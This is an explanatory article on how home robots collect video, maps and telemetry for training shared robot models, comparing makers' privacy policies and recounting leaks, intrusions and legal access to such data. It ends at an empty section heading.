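# Data from home robots and the training of shared robot models

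## What does a home robot record, and how does it reach a shared model?

For years, most home robots vacuumed floors and ran programs that engineers had written for one narrow job. Newer robots, built to handle dishes or laundry, run on a robot foundation model, a large model that developers train on data from many robots, tasks and places and then adapt to particular robots and jobs. A maker's fleet is all the robots in use that run versions of its model. Because they share a model, a mistake by one robot can in principle lead to better behavior in all of them.

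That possibility gives makers a strong reason to want recordings from robots at work. Chatbots learned from text that already existed, but, as MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out, no archive records how hard to press on a mop or how best to grip a cup. Somebody has to produce that data, and robots do so as they work in homes and workplaces. The recordings also show the layout of those places, what is in them and who is there.

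Many of the new models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a typical one, which also takes in the current position of the robot's joints and outputs an "action chunk", a short series of movements that the robot carries out before the model processes new images.

### What the robot records

*Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a four-minute run of 61 separate actions in which a robot walked around a full-sized kitchen, put away clean dishes, loaded dirty ones into the dishwasher and started it. The part of the model that moved the body received images from cameras in the head and palms, pressure readings from the fingertips, and the positions of the joints.

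Figure added palm cameras so that the robot can still see when it reaches into a cabinet and its head cameras cannot, so a recording may show the insides of cupboards as well as the room. The robot also has a microphone for spoken requests, which picks up other conversation too. Some robots carry depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view; *RationalVLA* (2025) used one on a robot arm.

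For training, software aligns these signals in time. In the recordings for *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), each time step holds one image from a fixed camera, one from a camera on the wrist, eight numbers for the arm's state, eight for its movement, and the instruction in words. At 30 steps a second, a common rate, four minutes at the dishwasher produce 7,200 steps. Engineers call the whole run, from start to success or failure, an episode.

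Instructions can be broad or narrow. *MolmoAct* (2025) collected data with a robot arm carried through living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms. It split "clean up the dishes" into smaller tasks, such as putting a bowl in the dishwasher and a fork in the sink, so that the model could learn each skill separately. Even without the images, someone could learn a fair amount about a household's day from a list of such instructions with times attached.

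When a robot gets stuck, say with a plate wedged in the rack, a person may take over by teleoperation, controlling it from a distance while watching through its cameras. The movements that free the plate make good training material because they show what the robot should have done in the situation it failed to handle. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) stored such corrections alongside the robots' own attempts. Some companies have people control the robot for the entire job. A MarketWatch reporter had an apartment cleaned by robots from a company called Tau, whose operators worked from a live video feed a few miles away.

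The industry calls the data a robot sends its maker telemetry, a term that covers everything from fault counts to video. Lighter telemetry includes the health, location and operating status that Figure tracks for each robot in its fleet. A complete recording of a robot doing a task in the kitchen is also telemetry, so a customer who reads that a robot "sends telemetry" learns very little about what it sends.

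### From the kitchen to the server and back

Two research reports from 2026 describe in detail the remaining steps between the robot and the shared model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* covers 96 robots doing jobs such as packing phones at workstations. Wang and colleagues ran 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, made drinks and packed shoes. Neither fleet worked in customers' homes, but a dishwasher episode would have to go through much the same stages.

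A recording is first stored in a buffer near the robot. In the 96-robot system, an on-site computer accumulated the frames of each episode and sent them to the training servers as a single record only after the job had ended and an operator had marked it a success or a failure. A phone-packing record was 1.58 gigabytes. If a robot broke down partway through a job, the system discarded the unfinished recording. A home robot can also delay its uploads until it is idle. Figure's robot has a fast wireless link for sending data while it stands on its charging dock.

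Images can also leave a building while a robot is working, separately from any upload for training. The 96 robots relied on a model running on cloud servers, so throughout each job they repeatedly sent their current camera images and waited for the next movements. Wang and colleagues instead sent copies of the model to the robots and uploaded episodes afterwards. In a home, a robot that relies on a cloud model would send out pictures of the kitchen whenever it works, even if the owner has refused all use of them for training. If the model runs on the robot, that refusal can keep the pictures inside the home.

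The next step is labeling. The simplest label is a single bit that records success or failure. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators supplied this label and also put the objects back for the next attempt. A customer's home has no such operator, so the owner answers a question on a phone, another model judges the result, or someone at the manufacturer watches the footage. Labels in words usually require closer viewing. The research dataset DROID holds 76,000 robot recordings from 564 scenes, and according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), its creators had the descriptions added later through a crowdsourcing platform. This is unremarkable for recordings of volunteers' laboratories and rooms, but doing the same with customers' recordings would let strangers see inside their homes.

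Training can be plain imitation. The server adjusts the model's parameters so that, given the images and instruction from a successful episode, the model becomes more likely to output the movements that the robot made. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also made use of failures. When an episode failed, the software took up to three seconds from just before its end and searched all the robots' successful episodes for moments that looked similar and had the arms in a similar position. It then trained more often on the closest matches, typically ten of them. If a robot fumbled a wineglass in one home, for example, the server would train more often on episodes in which robots in other homes had set wineglasses down safely, which the first robot's own memory would not contain.

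Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A second network estimates how likely a movement is to end in success, and training shifts the model toward movements with better estimates. This lets the model learn from failed episodes too. In their system, as in the similar one in *SOP* (2026), the server repeatedly draws on both new and older recordings. Episodes therefore stay useful after the day they arrive, which gives a maker that trains this way a reason to keep them.

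Someone has to test a new version of the shared model before it counts as an improvement. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 120 trials per task, 60 on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. Using new robots is a sensible precaution against a model that works only on the machines that supplied its data. The equivalent for a home robot would be a test in a kitchen that no robot in the fleet had recorded.

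The last stage is updating the robots. Wang and colleagues broadcast the current model to their robots after every 50 steps of training, while work was still going on. Figure can send new behaviors wirelessly to its entire fleet at once. Robots in the research fleets ran interim versions before the formal tests. That order is tolerable at a supervised workstation but would be a poor one in a kitchen with children.

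### Four things called a map

Arguments about robots and privacy often depend on whether the maker has "a map of your home", a phrase people use for at least four different things.

The oldest kind of record is a geometric floor plan. *SoK*, a survey by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) of security and privacy in robots that run on foundation models, lists simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) as the standard navigation technique in the previous generation of robots. The robot measures distances to walls and furniture, uses them to work out its own position, and fills in an outline of the rooms as it moves. A path planner then uses the outline to find a route that avoids obstacles. The plan shows little beyond where the robot can and cannot go.

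A map can also label objects within the outline, such as a dishwasher to the left of the sink or a cot in the second bedroom. With these labels, a robot in the hall can act on "go to the dishwasher" even when the dishwasher is out of view. Anyone who reads the map can also see what the household owns and what each room is for.

Stored video can also serve as a map, because footage from a moving camera usually contains enough geometry for software to reconstruct a floor plan. Figure's robots already turn images from their head cameras into a three-dimensional representation of their surroundings so that they can climb stairs. They do this live, but the same kind of computation works on saved footage. A maker that truthfully says it stores no floor plans could therefore still produce them for the homes it has on video.

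Finally, traces of a home's layout may remain in a model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. An attacker would have to extract this information by querying or analyzing the model, because a floor plan cannot be read directly from the weights. How much an attacker could recover presumably depends on how often the model was trained on data from the same home and on which weights changed. During the live stage of their experiment, for instance, Wang and colleagues changed only the part of the model that generates movements, not the part that processes images and language.

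A "home map" is best defined as any stored record from which someone can recover the layout or contents of a home. Floor plans, labeled maps and video all qualify, and so do model weights if someone can recover that information from them.

Older navigation systems need the floor plan, and they also need the labels if people are to send the robot to things by name. They do not need stored video. Some newer robots may manage without a stored plan. Figure lists no floor plan among the inputs to the part of its model that moves the body, and in *Project Go-Big* the company reports that its robots navigated cluttered spaces after training only on video filmed from a person's point of view. However, the software could still use a map elsewhere, and crossing one kitchen is easier than finding the laundry room behind two closed doors.

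What a VLA trains on is another matter, and the mathematics is short enough to show. Write *o* for an observation (the camera images and joint positions at one moment), *g* for the instruction, and *A* for the movements that followed in a successful episode. Imitation training adjusts the model π to raise

log π(*A* | *o*, *g*),

the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to those movements, given that observation and that instruction. *Learning from Fleet Experience* states its objective in this form, although its software optimizes a more convenient stand-in. No floor plan appears in the expression. The images appear in every term.

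A maker can leave the floor plan on the robot without affecting this kind of training, but if the training runs on the maker's servers, the images have to be uploaded. A promise that "your map never leaves the robot" is therefore easy to keep, and it doesn't cover the images, which reveal more. To keep the original images at home, a maker has to alter them before upload or move the training into the home.

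### Four ways to arrange the training

The options differ in what crosses the threshold of the home.

With central storage, the robot uploads whole episodes, including images, and the maker keeps the raw recordings on its servers. Training on recordings stored this way is called centralized training, and both research fleets described above used it.

With central storage of filtered recordings, the robot removes or alters part of each episode before uploading it, for example by blurring faces or keeping only the seconds around a failure. Training is still centralized, but the servers hold less data from the home.

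In federated learning, each client (a home, a site or a single robot) trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends a server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called a model update. The server combines the updates from many clients into one shared model and sends it back to them.

In on-device learning, the robot or a computer in the same building does the training, and neither recordings nor model updates leave the home. The maker can still send the robot new models trained elsewhere, but what the robot learns is not shared with robots in other homes.

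## What do robot makers collect today?

Robot makers seldom explain which training arrangement they use. Boston Dynamics, Figure and AGIBOT describe sending customers' data to the company, and none mentions federated learning or training inside the customer's building. They differ in how much data they receive before the customer has made any choice, and in how much the customer can refuse to send.

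The most useful document is one a maker has written about a particular robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, last updated on January 15, 2026, covers a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026), effective January 21, covers all the company's services. AGIBOT's *LinkSoul Platform Privacy Policy* (2026), effective April 30, applies to software that the Chinese robot maker's customers use to design and control a robot's interactions with people. The California company 1X sells NEO, a humanoid housekeeper that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. The company's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated October 27, describes data from its website and from dealings with customers and job applicants, but not from robot sensors. The main promises about NEO come from a company FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025).

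The evidence on three other makers is older or second-hand. *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, summarizes the privacy policy of Tau Robotics, whose robots clean San Francisco apartments for $30. Weave Robotics sells a laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, for $7,999. eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes the people who help the robot remotely, and Yanko Design's *Weave's $8,000 Isaac 1 Is the Home Robot That Dresses Like Furniture* covers the camera controls on a newer model. The source for iRobot, which makes robot vacuums, is the British version of its *Privacy Policy* that was online in April 2024, which the company may have since replaced.

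In the table, "not mentioned" means that the point does not appear in the maker's document, and "unclear" means that the accounts named above are not enough to determine the answer. Neither is evidence that a maker does or does not collect something.

| Maker | Data | Default | Training use | Human viewing | Retention | Owner's controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics, Spot (January 2026) | Metrics: use, faults, basic map facts. Logs: raw sensor data, sometimes images and sound | Metrics on; logs need the customer's authorization | Product improvement; model training not mentioned | Support staff and some product staff | Metrics: while useful. Logs: six months, longer if still needed | Withhold logs; turn off image logging; turn off metrics on some models |
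| 1X, NEO (October 2025 policy; 2025 FAQ) | Data from "real world tasks"; sensors not mentioned in policy | Training use on | Yes, for NEO's base model | Remote operators, with permission | Not mentioned for robot data | Training opt-out, operator hours, no-go zones, blurring |
| Figure (January 2026) | Photos, video and recordings of people and surroundings | Not mentioned | "Product development"; model training not mentioned | Service providers may receive data; staff viewing not mentioned | As long as business purposes require | Access and deletion requests, depending on the state |
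| AGIBOT, LinkSoul (April 2026) | Faces, voices, body movements, uploaded media | Varies with use | Product development; model training not mentioned | Staff, affiliates and contractors may have access | "Shortest time necessary" | Objection and erasure, depending on local law |
| Tau, according to Antipov (August 2026) | Continuous video, 3D room data, robot movements, operator commands | Always on | Yes | Live operator; later, staff and labeling contractors | No set limit | Closed rooms; deletion requests |
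| Weave, according to eWeek and Yanko Design | Head and wrist camera feeds | Unclear | Unclear | Remote specialists | Unclear | Cameras on Isaac 1 can be physically disabled |
| iRobot (online April 2024) | Cleaning times and bin events, among other data | Unclear | Product development; model training unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### What leaves without a decision by the customer

According to Spot's notice, Boston Dynamics automatically receives performance metrics whenever the robot, its tablet or the company's fleet software, Orbit, connects to the internet. These metrics include the robot's serial number, how long it has run, how far it has walked, and its falls, collisions and faults. Customers have to take a deliberate step to send images, audio or detailed point clouds, which are sets of measured positions in space that software can use to redraw a room.

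The metrics do contain a few facts about maps: how many waypoints the customer has recorded, how these connect, and how well the robot can locate itself. This is much less than a floor plan, since it lacks walls and distances, but an engineer could probably use it to tell a single long corridor from a site full of loops and to guess how much of the site the robot covers. Customers with the Enterprise version of Spot can turn the metrics off, but those with the Explorer version cannot. Working offline may only delay the transfer, because Boston Dynamics requires customers to connect the tablet to the robot periodically, which copies diagnostic data to the tablet, and then to put the tablet online.

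Service logs reveal far more. They hold raw sensor data and details of how Spot interpreted it. They also hold any images and sound it captured, unless the customer had turned off the "Log Images" setting at the time. Customers can send logs individually when Boston Dynamics asks for them, or authorize the robot to send all future logs whenever it is online. The company advises customers to send only images and audio they are comfortable with its engineers seeing and hearing. This advice is hard to follow because the company encrypts the logs and customers cannot open them.

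Orbit's cloud version holds a third set of data, including inspection videos, facility information and site maps. Boston Dynamics promises not to look at this data without the customer's permission. A maker that stores detailed workplace maps in the cloud therefore doesn't necessarily use them to improve its products.

Not every maker of workplace robots makes these distinctions. Standard Bots (2020) lists video from cameras on and around its equipment among the information it collects, and warns that the footage may show people and what they do. It also collects information about how customers have trained the equipment. The policy dates from June 2020, so it is poor evidence of what the company does now, but it shows that Spot's maker chose to separate metrics from images.

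The data iRobot lists for its subscription services looks more like Spot's metrics: cleaning times and durations, emptied bins and replaced bags. When it uses data to develop new products, the company relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require the customer's consent. This does not show what iRobot does with maps or camera images.

Figure uses a much broader category, "sensory data", which covers "photos, videos, or recordings of you and/or of your environment". The policy does not tie this category to the robot, so it would cover a photograph that a customer sends to the support desk as well as a robot's video of a kitchen. AGIBOT is far more specific about people. Its list includes facial features, body shape, tone of voice, joint positions, clothing and background audio. It does not include floor plans or furniture positions, perhaps because the platform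 deals with how robots interact with people rather than how they navigate.

Both companies treat children mainly as possible users. Figure asks people under 18 not to register or send it personal data, and AGIBOT promises to delete minors' data if it finds that it has collected any. Neither policy explains how the company would notice a child who never registered but appears in the footage, such as a toddler who walks past the robot. That is a serious omission for a robot meant to work in family homes.

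### When a person takes the controls

1X's home robot, NEO, works by itself by default, but the owner can schedule a teleoperation session with a 1X employee, called an Expert, for a chore it has not learned. *NEO Home Robot*, the company's launch announcement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes these sessions as a way of "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". When an Expert uses NEO to fold the owner's laundry, for example, 1X also gets a demonstration of how to fold it in that house.

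Owners have some say over the sessions. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners can use an app to set the hours when operators may take control, and The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can block any control they have not approved. 1X also promises no-go zones and blurring, but accounts of both differ in ways that would matter to a household.

The Robot Report describes no-go zones as places NEO will never enter. Ynetnews describes them as rooms, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that the robot may not enter under remote control. If Ynetnews is right, NEO could still go into a bedroom by itself with its cameras running.

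The scope of 1X's blurring is just as uncertain. The Jerusalem Post presents it as a way to stop the operator from seeing people, which might not change the copy that 1X stores. Ynetnews reports a wider promise to blur the faces of anyone who does not want to appear on video. To blur only those people, rather than everyone, the software would have to tell them apart from others in the house, which may require face recognition.

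The product page for 1X's NEO lists two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras, four microphones, and Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G connections. In its launch announcement, 1X promises that the robot will recognize when someone is addressing it, and so will listen and respond only when appropriate. To do this, NEO has to process at least some of the speech around it, but the product page doesn't specify whether the sound is saved or sent anywhere. Owners can also monitor and steer the robot remotely, so the privacy of other people in the home depends on the owner as well as the maker.

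Tau's safeguards for its fully teleoperated visits are stricter than 1X's in some respects and looser in others. Antipov reports that the microphones are off, so an operator can talk to residents through the robot's speaker but cannot hear them. Standard visits exclude the bedroom and bathroom unless the customer permits them, and customers can put any other room or object off limits beforehand. Only an operator on Tau's premises sees the live video, but the recording goes to employees who work on training, safety and quality, and to outside contractors who label data. Tau does not blur faces before using the footage.

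Weave's remote specialists step in much more briefly. When Isaac 0 meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it cannot fix, a specialist takes over for five to ten seconds, as eWeek reports, and can look through the cameras on the robot's head and wrists. Such short interventions limit how much the specialist sees live but not what the robot records in between, and it remains unclear how much of that Weave keeps.

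According to Yanko Design, Weave's Isaac 1 lets owners physically disable its cameras and visibly shows whether it is active or idle. With a physical control, owners don't have to trust a software setting. But a robot that needs to see to work would be of little use with its cameras disabled, so the control mostly protects people between chores. The company's policy still governs footage recorded during chores.

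### Refusing to supply training data

Tau is the most explicit about why it wants footage from homes. Its website says, "We use that footage to run the cleaning and to train the AI models", as quoted in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Recording is not optional. Tau also stores three-dimensional data about customers' rooms, which counts as a map in the broad sense used here. Elon, its robot for regular visits, is supposed to learn gradually where things are.

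The $30 price makes more sense when the footage is counted as part of the exchange. Each robot costs about $50,000 to build, according to CBS News figures cited by Antipov, and every visit takes an hour of an operator's time. The Gadgeteer (2026) concludes that for someone who objects to the video, "the $30 isn’t a deal, it’s the entire trade." An adult must be at home during the visit. Anyone present can stop it, including a roommate who never agreed to the booking, but the customer then loses the $30 unless Tau chooses to refund it.

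1X says in its FAQ, as quoted by TechRadar, that it uses data from real-world tasks to build NEO's base intelligence, that it neither sells the data nor uses it to profile owners, and that owners who do not want to take part "can always opt out". Training use is therefore on by default. This seems at odds with a report in The Jerusalem Post that 1X would ask everyone who pre-orders to let operators look into their homes so that it can collect training data. Ynetnews quotes the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as explaining, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product".

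The two accounts could both be true. Agreeing to operators may be separate from agreeing to training, or early buyers may get different terms from later ones. 1X does not appear to have published a privacy notice for the robot that would clarify this. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), last updated on October 28, refer buyers to the website policy and leave the terms of sale until purchase. Anyone who pays the deposit therefore consents to a policy that does not mention the robot's cameras. The deposit stays refundable for 14 days after 1X invites the person to buy, which should leave time to read the terms of sale.

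Few people outside the company yet know how these controls work in practice. In its launch announcement, 1X promised first deliveries in 2026. In May 2026, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that production was under way and that 1X planned to reach its first private customers by the end of the year. Contrary Research's *1X*, a 2026 company profile, states that initial consumer deployments have started, but these could be in trial households, so it is not certain that any paying customer has received a NEO.

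Figure says more about how much data it wants in its engineering announcements than in its privacy policy. The wireless link on its current robot, Figure 03, can send 10 gigabits a second, which Figure presents as a way for the whole fleet to upload terabytes for continuous learning. At that speed, a terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes. Most home internet connections are much slower, and a broadband line that uploads 100 megabits a second would need about 22 hours to send the same terabyte. The speed of the wireless link is therefore a measure of how quickly a robot can offload its data, and gives little indication of how much video leaves a home. To collect terabytes from a home, a maker would have to accept slow uploads, use a faster connection or select only the useful parts.

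By the time Figure had delivered more than 350 of these robots, it was calling each one "a data-collection engine" and reporting that a larger fleet produced more data for Helix, its AI model. But it had assigned many of them to its own research, data collection and housework trials, so these statements do not show what data it collects from private customers. Figure's privacy policy refers only to improving services through "testing, research, internal analytics and product development". That wording is broad enough to include training a model, but a customer who read only the policy might not realize it. Boston Dynamics and AGIBOT use phrases such as "product improvements" and "developing new products and services", which are just as unclear about model training.

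Price can also influence whether owners share their data. Figure promises not to penalize people for using their legal privacy rights, but it reserves the right, where the law allows, to offer service tiers whose price or quality reflects the value of the data it receives. If it did this for home robots, owners could have to pay more for privacy.

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a home robot learning from their data. Of the 870 who answered, 48 were happy to let it train in their homes and 340 called it a total breach of privacy. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome. This was an informal poll with jokey answers, so the results mean little, but default settings are likely to matter most for the unsure group. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025), the robotics entrepreneur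 Kyle Vogt offers makers a more optimistic precedent, saying that customers came to accept Airbnb and Uber, which also raised privacy concerns.

### How long recordings last

Of these makers, only Boston Dynamics says how many months it keeps robot recordings. It deletes service logs six months after upload unless it still needs them for a customer's request or to "support performance improvements". It keeps metrics for as long as they help to improve performance, and deletes data in Orbit's cloud within ten days after the customer's account is deactivated.

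AGIBOT promises to keep data only for the shortest time necessary for its purposes, and Figure keeps data for as long as its business purposes require. An owner can't tell from either statement whether video from last spring still exists. Antipov reports that Tau sets no limit. Keeping data without a fixed limit leaves more for an intruder to steal or a court to demand.

Companies also differ in where they store and process data. Boston Dynamics processes Spot's logs and metrics in the United States. AGIBOT tries to store data in the customer's region, such as the European Economic Area or Singapore, but in what it calls exceptional circumstances it may use technicians in China for support and service improvement. Someone on another continent can therefore work with data that is stored locally.

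A startup's recordings may also pass to another company, since Figure and 1X both reserve the right to transfer personal information in a merger or bankruptcy. 1X's FAQ promises not to sell robot data, but its transfer clause is in the website policy, and it is unclear whether that clause covers robot video. Buyers of a first-generation robot from a young company may want to ask what would happen to their recordings if the company were sold or went bankrupt.

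Tau will delete a customer's original videos on request and keep them out of future training sets, but it warns that it cannot remove their influence from models it has already trained. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that such influence on AI models in general is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". Opting out before using the robot therefore protects an owner more than requesting deletion later.

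### The makers' case for homes

Robot makers want data from homes because they consider factories too orderly. Factories would be easier places to collect data, since they are orderly, the tasks repeat, and an employer can tell workers about the cameras. Jang and colleagues call the home "the world’s most diverse environment", and Contrary Research reports that 1X considers it the best setting for training general-purpose robots. Figure expects a robot that can handle the variability of homes to manage the widest range of paid work too. Tau, which has a much smaller operation, believes that the only way to full autonomy is "to learn from real work in real homes", as quoted by KTVU.

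This argument is sensible, because a robot that has packed the same phone ten thousand times has learned little about sorting cutlery in an unfamiliar kitchen. But the companies making the argument also sell the robots, and the clutter they value as training material makes early robots bad at housework. Crowe thinks the home may be the worst environment for a robot at this stage, and recommends that 1X openly sell NEO as a robot operated by remote workers. That would bring in revenue and training data long before the robot could work alone.

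The argument from variety supports recording in many different homes, but some of the policies based on it go further. The hundredth hour in one kitchen presumably adds less variety than the first hour in another, so variety alone is a weak reason to record every customer continuously or to keep the video indefinitely.

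## What harm can recordings and maps of homes and workplaces do?

One worry about keeping video from every customer is that people, not just training software, may have access to it. Contractors and intruders have already looked through the cameras of home robots, police have obtained video from other home cameras, and one large robot maker has passed to a new owner along with its customers' data. Employers and partners could also misuse recordings, although there is less evidence of this.

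### Labelers and other insiders

The best documented leak involved images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum with a front-facing camera, which iRobot was developing. The test vacuums sent images from inside homes to iRobot's servers, and the company passed images to Scale AI, a San Francisco firm that hires gig workers to label training data. In 2020, workers in Venezuela shared at least 15 of the images in online groups where they discussed their work, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). One showed a minor and another a woman sitting on the toilet. The reporter, Eileen Guo, told Marketplace that the groups were on Facebook and Discord.

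The fifteen leaked images are a tiny fraction of the more than two million that iRobot had shared with Scale AI, a figure from the original 2022 investigation excerpted in beSpacific's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*. The leak was probably larger, since Guo's interviews with labelers and researchers suggested that other images had also ended up online.

iRobot stressed that the pictures came from employees and paid testers, who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. Its chief executive at the time, Colin Angle, defended the sharing of images as necessary for teaching robots to recognize objects. The company ended its contract with Scale AI and notified the people in the 15 images. It did not answer when asked whether it would tell other participants, and the testers who contacted MIT Technology Review had heard nothing.

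The testers' agreements allowed iRobot to use video and images for machine learning, but the copies they shared did not mention that other people would look at the recordings. iRobot replied that tests involving labeling had additional terms. It also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot worked, which is a lot to ask of a family at home. One tester received a $30 gift card for three months of daily recordings. Another, who works in bank IT, thought iRobot had disclosed the recording responsibly but objected to controls so loose that a contractor could export the data.

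Employees can also misuse recordings, as US regulators alleged in their 2023 case against the camera maker Ring. Footage from homes still goes to outside labelers, as the Roomba images did. Tau, the apartment-cleaning company, sends them footage of its paying customers without blurring faces.

### Intruders

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in an unknown number of homes across several American cities. Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets* describes how Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, was watching television with his family when his vacuum began to make a noise like a broken-up radio signal. He saw in the app that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. He reset the password and restarted the robot, but soon a voice was shouting racial slurs through its speaker, with his wife and teenage son in the room. In Los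 Angeles, an intruder used a vacuum to chase a dog, and five days later an owner in El Paso heard slurs from a vacuum too.

Ecovacs said it found no sign that anyone had hacked owners' accounts or its own systems. A security researcher, Dennis Giese, had reported serious flaws to the company in 2023. In August 2024 a spokesperson still said that Ecovacs would not fix them and that users did not need to "worry excessively", but the company then changed course. Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2024) of November 19, about six months after the intrusions, lists corrected software for the model Swenson owned and several others. Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2024) of December 17 covers a weakness in the PIN that protects live video. *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, still listed one problem with no fix available.

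NZCity's *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI* (2024), a republished ABC investigation, found that Ecovacs trained its models on data from customers who had joined a "product improvement program". The privacy policy allowed the company to collect floor plans, voice recordings, photos and video, and to keep recordings that customers had deleted in the app. Ecovacs said that the robots anonymized the data before uploading it, but a picture of a living room can identify a family without a name. In December 2025 the company disclosed in its *Security Announcement* (2025) that a flaw in its servers could have exposed home maps and camera footage and let outsiders control robots.

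The largest known exposure came to light in February 2026. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller when DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 other Romos in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and compile floor plans of the homes, and the robots' internet addresses showed roughly where those homes were. The sound and pictures were live, but the floor plans came from mapping data stored by DJI's system, according to DroneDJ (2026). Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, which alerted DJI.

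According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company found the fault itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it, and an investigation found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DJI installed fixes automatically on February 8 and 10. DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI paid one researcher $30,000 and corrected a separate PIN weakness by late February, with a broader upgrade still to come. DJI's statement also lists three security standards to which the Romo is already certified, so such certificates don't prove that a maker's servers are safe.

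The Ecovacs intruders frightened families. The Romo exposure has no known victims, but it was much larger, and someone less scrupulous could have found it first.

### What one household's data gives away

A floor plan and a work log can reveal a good deal even without video, which has received most of the public attention. Suppose a couple with a baby live in a three-bedroom apartment and have a cleaner on Wednesdays. Their robot keeps a floor plan, labels the objects it sees, and records when it worked and whether anyone was in the room.

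The floor plan shows the apartment's size, which gives a rough idea of its price, and the way from the front door to the largest bedroom. It doesn't show who lives there, and without an address it is of little use to a burglar. But the robot's internet address narrows the location to a town or district, and real estate agents publish floor plans with addresses. If the apartment has an unusual shape, someone could search those plans for a match.

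A floor plan with labeled objects also describes the family. A cot in the second bedroom suggests a baby, two desks suggest that both adults sometimes work at home, and a pill organizer by the kettle suggests that one of them is being treated for something. Any of these guesses could be wrong, since the cot may be for a visiting grandchild, but together they form a fairly detailed profile.

The log adds time. Suppose the robot starts in the living room at ten every Tuesday and, over six months, finds nobody there on 24 Tuesdays out of 26. A simple way to estimate the chance that the room will be empty next Tuesday is to add one imagined case of each outcome, so that a short record never produces certainty:

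(24 + 1) / (26 + 2) ≈ 0.89.

After a single empty Tuesday, the same formula gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or about 0.67, so months of records turn a weak guess into one that a burglar might act on. The records also show changes in the household. If one desk goes unused from March onward, one of the couple may have lost a job, started commuting or moved out. The Wednesday entries record the hours of the cleaner, who may not know that this record exists.

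*Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* (Corbett, 2026) lists home layouts and daily routines among the information hackers could obtain. It also describes a 2020 study in which researchers in Singapore and Maryland showed that a vacuum's navigation sensor can pick up sound from vibrations. A robot without a microphone may therefore still be able to record sound.

People fear this kind of inference, but there are no reports from the Ecovacs or Romo cases of anyone using a floor plan or a schedule to choose a victim. Such a crime would be hard to trace back to a robot, however, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

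### Police and governments

The closest documented case of police using stored video from a home device involves a doorbell camera. Popular Science cites reports that in early 2026 Google retrieved footage from a Nest doorbell for an abduction investigation in the United States, despite earlier indications that the footage no longer existed. Few people would object to that use, but owners evidently cannot be sure which copies of a recording survive, and device makers may not know either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, cites a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organizations knew where all their sensitive data was.

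American police normally need a warrant to search a home, but the protection is less certain when a company holds video of the same rooms. Under older Supreme Court decisions, people largely lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception and required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, but it did not decide whether police need one for a robot's floor plan.

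The Stored Communications Act of 1986 fills part of the gap. It bars companies that store people's files from volunteering the contents to the government, except in cases such as life-threatening emergencies. Police generally obtain a warrant instead. But for storage services, the ban covers only material that a company keeps solely to store or process for the customer and has no permission to access for other services. A maker that trains its own model on customers' video arguably has such permission. An owner who agrees to training might therefore weaken the recordings' legal protection against the police, though a court could read the law differently. Storing the data abroad would not necessarily help, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they keep it.

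In the European Union, national criminal procedure governs what police can demand, and a 2016 directive requires police to handle personal data only in ways that are necessary and proportionate. Since August 2026, a regulation on electronic evidence has let authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data directly. For content such as video, a judge or court must approve the order, and the suspected crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation applies to online services in which storing users' data is a defining component, so it might cover a robot with a cloud video archive but probably not one that only uploads fault counts.

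Police can also seize a robot and search its memory. That usually means coming to the home with a warrant, so the owner at least finds out, which may not happen when police request the data from a company.

Access by foreign governments is mostly a fear. US lawmakers from both parties have warned for years about DJI and other Chinese manufacturers, on evidence that Popular Science calls murky. The worry has a clearer basis in law, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work. Researchers have reported that humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree send telemetry to servers in China, but this doesn't show that any official has looked at the data.

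### When the maker changes hands

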